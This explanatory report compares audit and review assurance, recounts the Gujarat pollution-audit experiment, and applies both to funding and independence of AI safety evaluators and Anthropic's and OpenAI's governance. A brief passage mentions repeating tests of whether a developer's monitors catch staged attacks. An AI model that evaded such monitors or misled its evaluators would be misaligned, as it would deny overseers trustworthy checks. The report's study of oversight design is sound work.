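The researchers also followed companies that changed service. Those that moved between a review and an audit showed no significant change on any of the four measures, whereas scores generally changed in the expected direction after other moves, such as from a review to a compilation. This makes it less likely that lasting differences between companies explain the main result. But companies kept the same service in more than 95% of cases, and those that switched may have done so because something else in the business changed.

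### What lenders pay for

Banks lose money if they trust the wrong accounts, so the interest they charge is some evidence of what they think each service is worth. In the earlier version of the study, companies with reviews paid 0.62 percentage points less than similar companies with compilations, and companies with audits paid another 0.53 points less. A review therefore brought 54% of the audit's saving over a compilation, for 38% of the extra fee. (The 77% in the published study is higher partly because it counts from accounts that companies prepared alone.)

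A company can work out whether the next service up pays for itself:

break-even debt = extra fee / reduction in the interest rate

On these estimates, a review pays for itself at about $1.3 million of debt and an audit at about $2.5 million. In *When an audit isn't worth the cost* (Ryan, 2023), Badertscher says that reviews were "pretty darn close to the audits" in quality, but that an audit may still be worth buying for the lower interest rate.

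An older experiment found similar proportions. Bandyopadhyay and Francis (1995) asked 67 bankers to assess a borrower whose accounts came with different levels of assurance. The bankers wanted 0.28 percentage points less interest with a review than with a compilation, and a further 0.25 points less with an audit. They put the chance of making the loan at 26% with a compilation, 48% with a review and 62% with an audit. The review therefore brought a little over half of the audit's benefit, both on the interest rate and on the chance of getting the loan. The experiment avoids the main weakness of studies of real loans, which is that companies choose their own level of assurance, but bankers may behave differently when lending real money.

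Blackwell, Noland and Winters (1998), in *The Value of Auditor Assurance*, studied 212 revolving credit agreements, under which a company can borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. After adjusting for risk and loan terms, they found that companies with audits paid interest rates about 0.25 percentage points lower than companies without audits. The saving covered between 28% and 50% of a typical audit fee and was larger for smaller companies.

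The best-known study is Minnis (2010), *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, published as an article in 2011. Minnis used 26,005 sets of annual accounts from 12,802 private companies, 23% of them audited. He estimated separate equations for the interest rates of audited and unaudited companies, and a third for the decision to buy an audit, then used them to predict each company's rate with and without an audit. On average, an audit lowered the rate by 0.64 percentage points, or by 0.42 when he compared only companies of similar size. At the average debt of $3.6 million, a reduction of 0.64 points saved about $23,000 a year, roughly the price of an audit.

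Minnis also found that lenders relied more on audited figures. When a company had more property and equipment relative to its total assets, its interest rate fell further if the accounts were audited. Audited profits better predicted the next year's cash flow, explaining about 29% of the variation, compared with 20% for unaudited profits. This suggests that banks valued the information in the accounts, not only the company's willingness to hire an auditor.

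Researchers disagree more about reviews. Minnis found no significant difference in interest rates between companies with reviews and companies with compilations, even though his data came from the same supplier as Badertscher and colleagues' data. Bernard and Sutherland report that Blackwell and colleagues also found little difference. In studies of crowdfunding, by contrast, companies raised more money with a review than without one, even when the law required it. They did better still when they had chosen to be reviewed. The first result suggests that investors value the check itself, and the second suggests that they also see the choice to be reviewed as a good sign.

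### How far the companies' own choices distort the results

Well-run companies may be more likely to buy audits and would get cheaper loans anyway, in which case a simple comparison of audited and unaudited companies exaggerates the benefit of an audit. But banks may also insist on audits from borrowers they distrust, and then the comparison understates the benefit. Minnis's third equation was meant to deal with both problems. It required a variable that affects whether a company buys an audit but has no other connection with its interest rate. Minnis used the share of companies in the same state that had audits, reasoning that state rules on accountants and taxes influence how many companies buy one.

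Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, doubted that this worked. The share ranged from 8.1% to 38.5%, which seemed too wide a gap for state rules to explain, and differences in wealth or industry might also affect interest rates. Minnis also lacked the terms of individual loans and had to calculate each company's interest rate by dividing its interest payments by its debt. If an auditor finds a debt that the company left out, the calculated rate falls even though the bank charges the same rate.

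Cassar used a federal survey of small businesses to show how much the missing details matter. Interest rates on fixed-rate loans were 1.45 percentage points higher than on floating-rate ones. If audited companies were 44 percentage points less likely to have a fixed-rate loan, which Cassar did not show, that alone would make their average interest rate 0.64 points lower. In the survey, the link between audits and interest rates was no longer significant once he controlled for company size.

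A newer study, *Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (Ichev, Koren and colleagues, 2026), examined 7,420 small private companies that did not have to buy an audit and found that those that bought one paid about 1.7 percentage points more interest rather than less. The researchers' explanation is that risky companies buy audits to borrow more than they otherwise could, and lenders still charge them for the risk. An audit can therefore be valuable even to a company that pays a high rate, since the bank might have refused the loan without it.

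The evidence that lenders value audits is good, because the bankers' experiment and the British credit ratings do not depend in the same way on comparing companies that made different choices about audits. The size of the benefit is much less certain. For reviews, the experiment and the crowdfunding results are stronger evidence than the 94% figure, and they suggest that a review brings a substantial part of the benefit of an audit.

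### Why a light check can be enough for a bank

Settled accounting standards make a reviewer's comparisons useful. Companies that follow the same rules record a sale or a debt in much the same way, so an unusual figure stands out. Sageworks, which supplied the data to Minnis and to Badertscher and colleagues, built its database so that accountants and banks could compare a business with others in its industry.

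Lenders can also compare the accounts with other records. The cash balance has to match the bank's own figures, and Cassar notes that many lenders ask for tax returns. A company seeking a loan has reason to exaggerate its profits to the lender but to report low profits to the tax authority, which can penalise false statements. The lender can ask about any large gap between the two profit figures.

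Most lenders deal with a borrower for years and can ask for more assurance when they become worried. According to *Which Level of Assurance Is Right for Your Organization?*, a guide from the accounting firm Porte Brown, lenders may require a higher level of assurance from a company that has broken its loan conditions. But banks relaxed their checks on construction companies shortly before that industry suffered badly. Lisowsky, Minnis and Sutherland (2019), in *Economic Growth and Financial Statement Verification*, found that during the housing boom before 2008, banks cut back on collecting audited accounts from construction companies at nearly twice the rate for other industries.

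Owners also risk a lot by lying to a bank. They may have pledged property or personally guaranteed the loan, and knowingly making a false statement to get a loan from an American bank is a federal crime. The accountant can be sued for careless work, although Bernard and Sutherland find this risk lower with private clients than with listed ones. A bank can also spread its losses by charging each of its many borrowers slightly more, so it can tolerate an occasional fraud that the reviewer misses. Reviews therefore work in this market in large part because of protections the reviewer does not provide.

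### Leaving the check of controls to management

Listed American companies must have their accounts audited. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added requirements for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and correct errors in its accounts. Under section 404(a), managers must assess these controls and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to report on them too.

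GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) explains that in July 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from section 404(b), which requires an outside auditor to give a conclusion on a company's internal controls. These companies' accounts still get a full audit, but investors have only the managers' own assessment of whether the controls work. The exemption therefore removes the requirement for outside assurance of the controls rather than replacing it with a lighter review.

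Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what the exemption saved and cost between 2007 and 2014. They estimated savings of $388 million by comparing the growth in audit fees at exempt companies with the growth at other companies. The costs came from companies that failed to disclose that their controls were ineffective. Because these companies did not fix the problems, their operating performance was $719 million lower in total. Their share prices also took longer to reflect the bad news, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

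Together the two costs are more than four times the saving, but adding them overstates the loss, because a delayed fall in price mostly moves losses from shareholders who sell early to people who buy at too high a price. Even without the $935 million for the delayed fall, the lost performance is almost twice the fees saved. The estimate of lost performance is also uncertain, because the researchers had to infer which companies had undisclosed weaknesses, and companies with poor controls may perform badly for other reasons.

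Defenders of the exemption point to the burden on small companies. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that smaller companies paid proportionately more for the controls audit, even under a new auditing standard meant to make that audit easier to scale down. They acknowledge that this does not prove the audit costs more than it is worth.

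Other defenders argue that the managers' assessment provides much of the benefit. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compares listed companies worth less than $150 million. After section 404(a) began to apply to the exempt companies, their risk of serious misstatement fell more than that of the small companies that also needed the controls audit. This is evidence that a company can improve its accounts by assessing its own controls. But the exempt companies started without either requirement, so they had more room to improve, and a larger fall does not mean that their accounts became equally reliable. The result is also consistent with the finding of Ge and colleagues, since managers can become more careful overall while some still report that weak controls are sound.

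Every exempt company saves the fee, while the losses fall on investors in the minority of these companies that have hidden weaknesses. Most small companies therefore have a reason to support the exemption even if investors lose more than the companies save. freewritings.law (2018) described bills in Congress that would have extended the exemption to more companies, including those with low revenue. In 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, changed its rules to exempt many low-revenue companies.

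### Sustainability reports in the European Union

The European Union started with limited assurance for sustainability reports and planned to move to full assurance, which it calls "reasonable assurance", later. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires companies to get limited assurance for their reporting on matters such as emissions and working conditions. It also required the European Commission to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028, if the Commission first found the change feasible for auditors and companies.

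In February 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this second step to spare companies the higher cost. The European Parliament and the member states agreed, and the change became law in early 2026. Limited assurance is now the lasting requirement, and it applies to far fewer companies than the original directive covered, mainly those with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual sales.

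The Commission's reason was cost, not evidence that a limited check catches most errors in these reports. A reviewer of a sustainability report also has less evidence to check it against than a reviewer of accounts. The EU's reporting standards date only from 2023, so there are few past reports to compare with a new one. Some figures can be checked against other records, such as fuel bills for a company's own emissions. But if a company reports that its suppliers treat their workers well, a reviewer who only compares documents and questions managers may have no independent record to check the claim against.

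## Who picks and pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

A company that wants a bank loan usually chooses and pays its own auditor, but the bank can refuse the loan if it doesn't trust the accounts. People who live near a polluting plant have no such power. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have their emissions audited every year, because government inspections were failing to enforce the legal limits. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that tested what would change if plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

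### Audits under the old system

An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, this was close to a full check, with physical samples and laboratory tests. The rules also tried to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed qualified staff and a certificate from the regulator, renewed every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose the certificate for filing an inaccurate report.

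Many auditors seem to have skipped some measurements. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Plants and auditors said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

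Neither the plant nor its auditor gained from an accurate report. For a plant above the limit, an honest audit cost more and could lead to a fine or closure. A plant below the limit also had little reason to pay for real measurements, because the regulator didn't believe anyone's figures. An auditor who reported violations risked losing clients to a more lenient competitor, a problem known as auditor shopping. False figures harmed the plant's neighbors, but unlike a firm's investors, they had no payment to withhold.

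### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit, from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that their readings might be checked, but in the first year the rules set no penalty for inaccuracy.

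In the second year the researchers also began to pay for accuracy. They scored each auditor on the gap between the auditor's readings and the repeat readings:

error for one pollutant = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on the same scale. The researchers averaged the errors for water and air pollutants and ranked the auditors. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

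Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

### What happened to the reports

The repeat measurements showed that auditors under the old rules were inventing figures. For dust in boiler smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and only 7% were above it. In the repeat measurements, 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Apparently, auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit even for clean plants, to save the cost of measuring.

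The table covers all the pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from the study's figures, on the assumption that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to repeat measurements | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
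| Detection rate | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit is really above it | 34% | 8% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Under the old rules, a reading had a 44% chance of being above the limit, and that chance fell only to 34% when an auditor reported it as within the limit. These audits were expensive but provided very little information because the auditors had a reason to make up readings.

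The improvement came from a change in how the same audit firms reported, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Some false reporting continued, however. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' dust readings fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

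### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution did not clearly differ. For one common measure of organic waste in water, 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. The overall difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

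The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut pollution were mostly those far above it. These plants were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when inspectors found a plant above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when they found one at less than 1.5 times the limit. Better audits therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was already willing to punish it.

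Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300. They call these estimates tentative because they had to borrow figures for the harm from pollution and could count only part of what plants spent on reducing it.

### Which change made the difference

The researchers tested the changes together, so they can credit the fall in pollution and most of the gain in honesty only to the whole package. The accuracy bonus has the best separate evidence because it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling gradually as plants cleaned up, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group when the bonus began. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because something else could have changed at the same time.

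There is also weak evidence that repeat measurements work by themselves. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients among those plants had recently had a repeat measurement. There is no evidence on the separate effects of random assignment or the central pool.

The researchers doubt that the parts would work alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the figures, or share the money with the plant. Repeat measurements would do little if plants still chose the auditor, because a reputation for leniency would bring in work. Even an auditor the regulator assigns at random will cut corners if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

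### Freedman and Scholl on a market of AI auditors

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants private organisations to check AI systems under government licence. The government would set safety standards, and the licensed verifiers would compete to test whether developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that passed would get some protection from legal liability. Verifiers that failed to uphold the standards could lose their licences. Several bills take up similar ideas.

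The best argument for this plan is that it separates jobs that one company now often does. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as separate entities. Freedman also hopes to separate the factual question of how safe a system is from the political question of what to do about it. Competition should give verifiers a reason to find better tests, and the government would not need to employ all the experts.

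The AI policy researcher Keller Scholl argues against the plan in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He compares the verifiers to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If the agency would not give the bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The agencies had government approval, as Freedman's verifiers would. But a strict agency would have lost business at once, while a lenient one faced penalties only years later, and these were never large enough to threaten its survival.

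Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this comparison. One study of a single rating agency found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

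Scholl adds that an AI developer's customers may not insist on a strict verifier. A home buyer wants the house to meet the fire code because they could die in a fire, but a company buying an AI system may prefer one with more features and fewer restrictions if other people would bear most of the harm.

The Gujarat experiment supports Scholl's view that licences are a weak safeguard. Auditors there also needed a licence and could lose it, yet under the old rules they missed about two-thirds of the violations. The threat of losing the licence had little effect because hardly anyone checked their work. The experiment also suggests a problem with letting developers opt in. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, but about 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year, and there were signs that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were among them. Developers with the most to hide could avoid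 a voluntary check even more easily.

On the other hand, the reform kept private auditors, and many of the same firms became much more honest. Scholl considers random assignment but objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. In Gujarat, some competition remained under random assignment. Once the accuracy bonus began, auditors competed for a higher fee, and the most accurate half earned 50% more than the least accurate quarter. Freedman could keep licensed private verifiers without letting developers choose among them. The old market offers some evidence in Freedman's favour, since auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge somewhat more, but this was clearly not enough to make auditors report honestly.

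Paying AI verifiers for accuracy would be harder, because it requires a second measurement that everyone accepts as closer to the truth. A second team could repeat a test of whether OpenAI's monitors catch staged attacks, but it could not measure in the same way whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is acceptably low. Random assignment also works best with many auditors who can start work quickly, but there are only a few AI evaluators, and they need time to learn each developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know a client is costly.

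### How AI evaluators are funded now

METR takes no money from AI companies and depends mostly on donations. Its donors include The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments.

Donors have committed much more to METR in 2026 than before. In 2024, METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* that it would receive about $17 million, its share of $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. On August 14, 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Donors can spread a commitment over several years, so the $142 million a year in some press coverage, which doubles this figure, is not a reliable guide to annual income.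 By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate, $71 million would pay for more than 100 audits at their lowest level, but METR also has to fund its research from the same money.

METR does accept what it describes as a significant amount of free use of developers' models. It uses the models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing a developer's goodwill could make much of its work more expensive. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged this conflict of interest in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts. METR was then also open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

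A donor can also have a stake in a developer. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the writer Kevin Bass's claim that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Protos did not verify the claim. Bass says the money flows through two organisations. Neither is on METR's public list of supporters, but that list is incomplete. Moskovitz says the foundation holds all the shares and he gets no personal benefit from them. The general concern is reasonable even if this claim is wrong, and METR could address it by publishing how much each donor gives and any large holdings they have in developers.

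Refusing payment solves only part of the problem the Gujarat reform addressed, because developers still decide whom to invite. One interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that evaluators have to stay on developers' "good side" because access is voluntary. Duflo and colleagues expected the same problem if auditors were paid from a central pool but chosen by the plants, which would still have had a reason to shop for a favourable auditor. METR depends less on invitations than an auditor who lives on fees, and it evaluates some models, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, without the company's involvement. But it can't study a developer's unreleased models or internal safeguards unless the developer gives it access.

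Evaluators that charge developers also have to worry about losing the fee. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are so small that one regular client matters a great deal. Their staff may also own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope for a job at one they are assessing. Most of the evaluators now in demand are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. If demand grows faster than donations, more evaluators will probably have to charge the companies they check.

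### Alternatives to payment by the developer

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties. To stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, they want standard contracts, and they want a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors. These rules would make conflicts easier to see, but disclosure alone would not have helped much in Gujarat, where everyone already knew who paid the auditor.

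Their proposal for an "auditor of auditors" comes closer to what worked in Gujarat. It would be a nonprofit body modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since 2002. The government would approve its standards, and the body would have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their size, and the body could assign the auditors and pay them from that fund.

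Insurance is another possibility. After a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie offer this association as a model for AI. An insurer that has to pay for an explosion has an incentive to find the fault beforehand. That incentive is weaker for the worst AI risks, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe would cost far more than that.

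Whoever repeats the auditors' tests would also need to be financially independent of developers. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains could shrink over time if the people repeating the measurements colluded with the auditors.

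## Who wants AI developers' safety claims checked

A company that sells shares to outsiders usually has a reason to pay for audits, because investors offer less for shares in a company they can't check. In November 2026 Anthropic offered the public about $81 billion of shares in the largest stock market debut on record, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). American securities law required audited accounts for the sale, but it did not require anyone outside Anthropic to check what the company told investors about the safety of its models.

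The table lists the parties that a false safety claim by Anthropic or OpenAI could hurt, and what each could do about it.

| Party | What it could lose | Claim it most needs checked | Power to demand a check | Would limited assurance be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and managers | Wealth, jobs, control | Staff follow the safety framework | Can order any check | Often, because they can investigate further |
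| Outside shareholders | Their investment | The company has disclosed serious risks and incidents | Few or no votes; can sell or sue | Not if managers might deceive them |
| Lenders | Loans and interest | No safety failure will interrupt revenue | Can set loan terms | Usually |
| Boards and trusts | The company's mission | A model is safe enough to release | Can replace managers or directors | Not for major releases |
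| Employees | Shares, jobs, reputation | Managers act on internal warnings | Can resign or speak out | Rarely, because managers supply most of the evidence |
| Business customers | Data, money, working systems | The model is reliable and secure | Can set contract terms or switch | For low-stakes uses |
| Insurers | Payouts, up to the policy limit | Safeguards prevent the insured losses | Can refuse cover or charge more | Usually |
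| Rival developers | Public trust in the industry | Competitors keep to their safety rules | Almost none alone | No, because they suspect one another |
| Governments | Public safety and national security | The risk of catastrophe is low | Can pass laws and set purchasing rules | Not for the worst risks |
| The public | Lives and livelihoods | The risk of catastrophe is low | Can vote, protest or sue | Not for the worst risks |

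### Anthropic's shareholders, founders and trust

Anthropic's seven founders each keep about 3.2% of the Class A shares, the kind the company sold to the public, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each stake is worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders also run a separate company, Founder LLC, whose one special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Their Class A shares bring their total to about 61%, so together they could vote down a proposal for an outside safety audit even if every other shareholder supported it.

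Some of the largest new investors have no vote on such matters. In a separate deal, seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of stock that generally carries no votes, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Investors with that much at stake would normally be the most likely to insist on a check, but Google competes with Anthropic, and several of the companies sell it chips or computing power. A check that delayed a new model could reduce those suppliers' sales.

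Investors without votes can still offer less for shares. But Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed, after a filing with 93 pages of risks, some of them catastrophic. Buyers may have thought a catastrophe very unlikely, or expected most of the harm to fall on other people. Either way, the price gave the founders little reason to offer more assurance.

The founders have their own reasons to want checks. A serious accident could ruin the company, and they can't watch every employee. A private report would be enough for them, but outsiders can rely on a check only if they see its results.

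The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the best combination of motive and power to have Anthropic's safety claims checked. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they elect and remove a majority of the board. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can replace most of the directors who could. A blog post by thesythesis.ai, *The Filing*, says the trust can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Trustees who rely on managers for information have good reason to request one.

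A drawback of the trust's control of the board is that it makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the committee that nominates directors need not be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI also separates ownership from control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company in October 2025, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Later funding rounds have changed these shares. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time.

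The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed this but found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff. All its members serve part-time. The group also noted that two new directors of both OpenAI and the Foundation run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and the committee.

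A part-time committee without staff could benefit from an outside check more than most boards, because it can't test the evidence itself. But the Foundation's equity and share rights in OpenAI, the company it oversees, were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). An adverse report could reduce the money it has for charitable work. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware address part of this conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security.

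### How a stock market listing helps

A listing gives shareholders a stronger right to sue. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public is liable to the buyers for a materially false statement in its registration document, even if it didn't know the statement was false. Directors and the banks that manage the sale are liable too, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. Banks usually ask lawyers to state in a letter that nothing has come to the lawyers' attention to suggest that the document is misleading. The wording resembles a limited assurance conclusion, but lawyers can't tell from documents and interviews with managers whether a model's safeguards work.

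Investors suing over a statement outside the registration document generally have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). A promise that vague would be hard to prove false, whereas a single counterexample could disprove OpenAI's claim to monitor every agentic application of Astra. Liability therefore gives a listed developer a reason to check specific claims before publishing them, but also to make fewer of them.

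Buyers who sue over the registration document can recover at most what they paid, which totaled about $81 billion in Anthropic's public sale. Any money recovered would go to investors, not to people harmed by a model. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Investors who buy its shares privately can sue for fraud, but the stricter rule for registration documents does not protect them.

### Lenders, customers and insurers

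Anthropic's lenders have little at stake compared with its planned spending. WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* puts its debt at $6.2 billion and its commitments for computing power and infrastructure at about $900 billion. Other companies have done much of the borrowing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, reports that one company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic owes about $35 billion, and that the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. Lenders covered by that guarantee have more reason to study Broadcom's finances than Anthropic's safety claims.

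A safety failure could still hurt these lenders if it cut Anthropic's revenue. The company has warned that slower growth could lead to defaults, because its customers pay for what they use while many of its costs are fixed. Lenders could require a safety check in the loan contract, as they do with audited accounts. They would mainly want to know whether an incident could interrupt payments, and limited assurance might satisfy them if they also had a guarantee or other security.

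Business customers have more influence. Anthropic's five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. That is about $1.7 billion each on average. Customers of that size can require a check in their contracts, and many smaller ones want the same assurance about their data. Anthropic and OpenAI already buy SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives full assurance on controls such as those protecting customers' data.

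Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give a formula for what an AI investment is worth to someone who dislikes risk:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × standard deviation of the return)

Suppose a customer expects to gain $10 million from using Claude, with a standard deviation of $20 million and a risk aversion of 0.2. Using Claude is then worth $6 million to the customer ($10 million minus 0.2 × $20 million). If an outside check led to fixes that halved the standard deviation, the value would rise to $8 million, so the customer would pay up to $2 million for the check. This calculation counts only the customer's own returns, so harm to other people does not affect the result unless the customer has to pay for it.

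Insurers could require checks too. Tomei and colleagues point to insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers charge less to companies with good security and may refuse to cover those without it. But insurers have no direct financial stake in losses above the policy limit. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. With $300 million of cover, a check that reduced the chance of a full payout from 1% to 0.5% would save the insurer $1.5 million on average. That could pay for an audit at one of the two lower levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, but not for much more.

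### Employees, rivals, governments and the public

Employees often know about a problem first, and developers rely on their skills. Employees who own shares have a reason to prevent an accident, but also a reason to keep quiet about a warning that could lower the share price. An outside reviewer could confirm employees' concerns without making them accuse their managers in public. Limited assurance would help them less than full assurance, because the reviewer would hear mostly from managers.

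Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each developer therefore gains from checks on its rivals, but it can't require those checks, and it would prefer not to be the only one to slow down for safety. Developers could solve this by agreeing to accept checks together, but only if the checks were thorough enough to catch a company that cheated.

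Governments can require checks by law, but they also have power as customers and as supervisors of nonprofits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before letting it restructure. A government doesn't always want the most thorough check, because it may want a powerful model quickly for its own military or economic purposes.

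Members of the public have little power except through governments and courts. Moran (2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm. Such a suit might force a developer to disclose documents, but it is harder to win before anyone has been hurt.

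### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. A check that halves the risk is worth $5 billion to society and $0.5 billion to the owners. In general:

value to society = reduction in risk × harm

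value to owners = reduction in risk × the smaller of the harm and the company's value

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it or to buy insurance against it.

The table applies the formulas to three cases. In each, the check reduces the risk from 1% to 0.5%, and courts make the company pay for as much of the harm as it can afford. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

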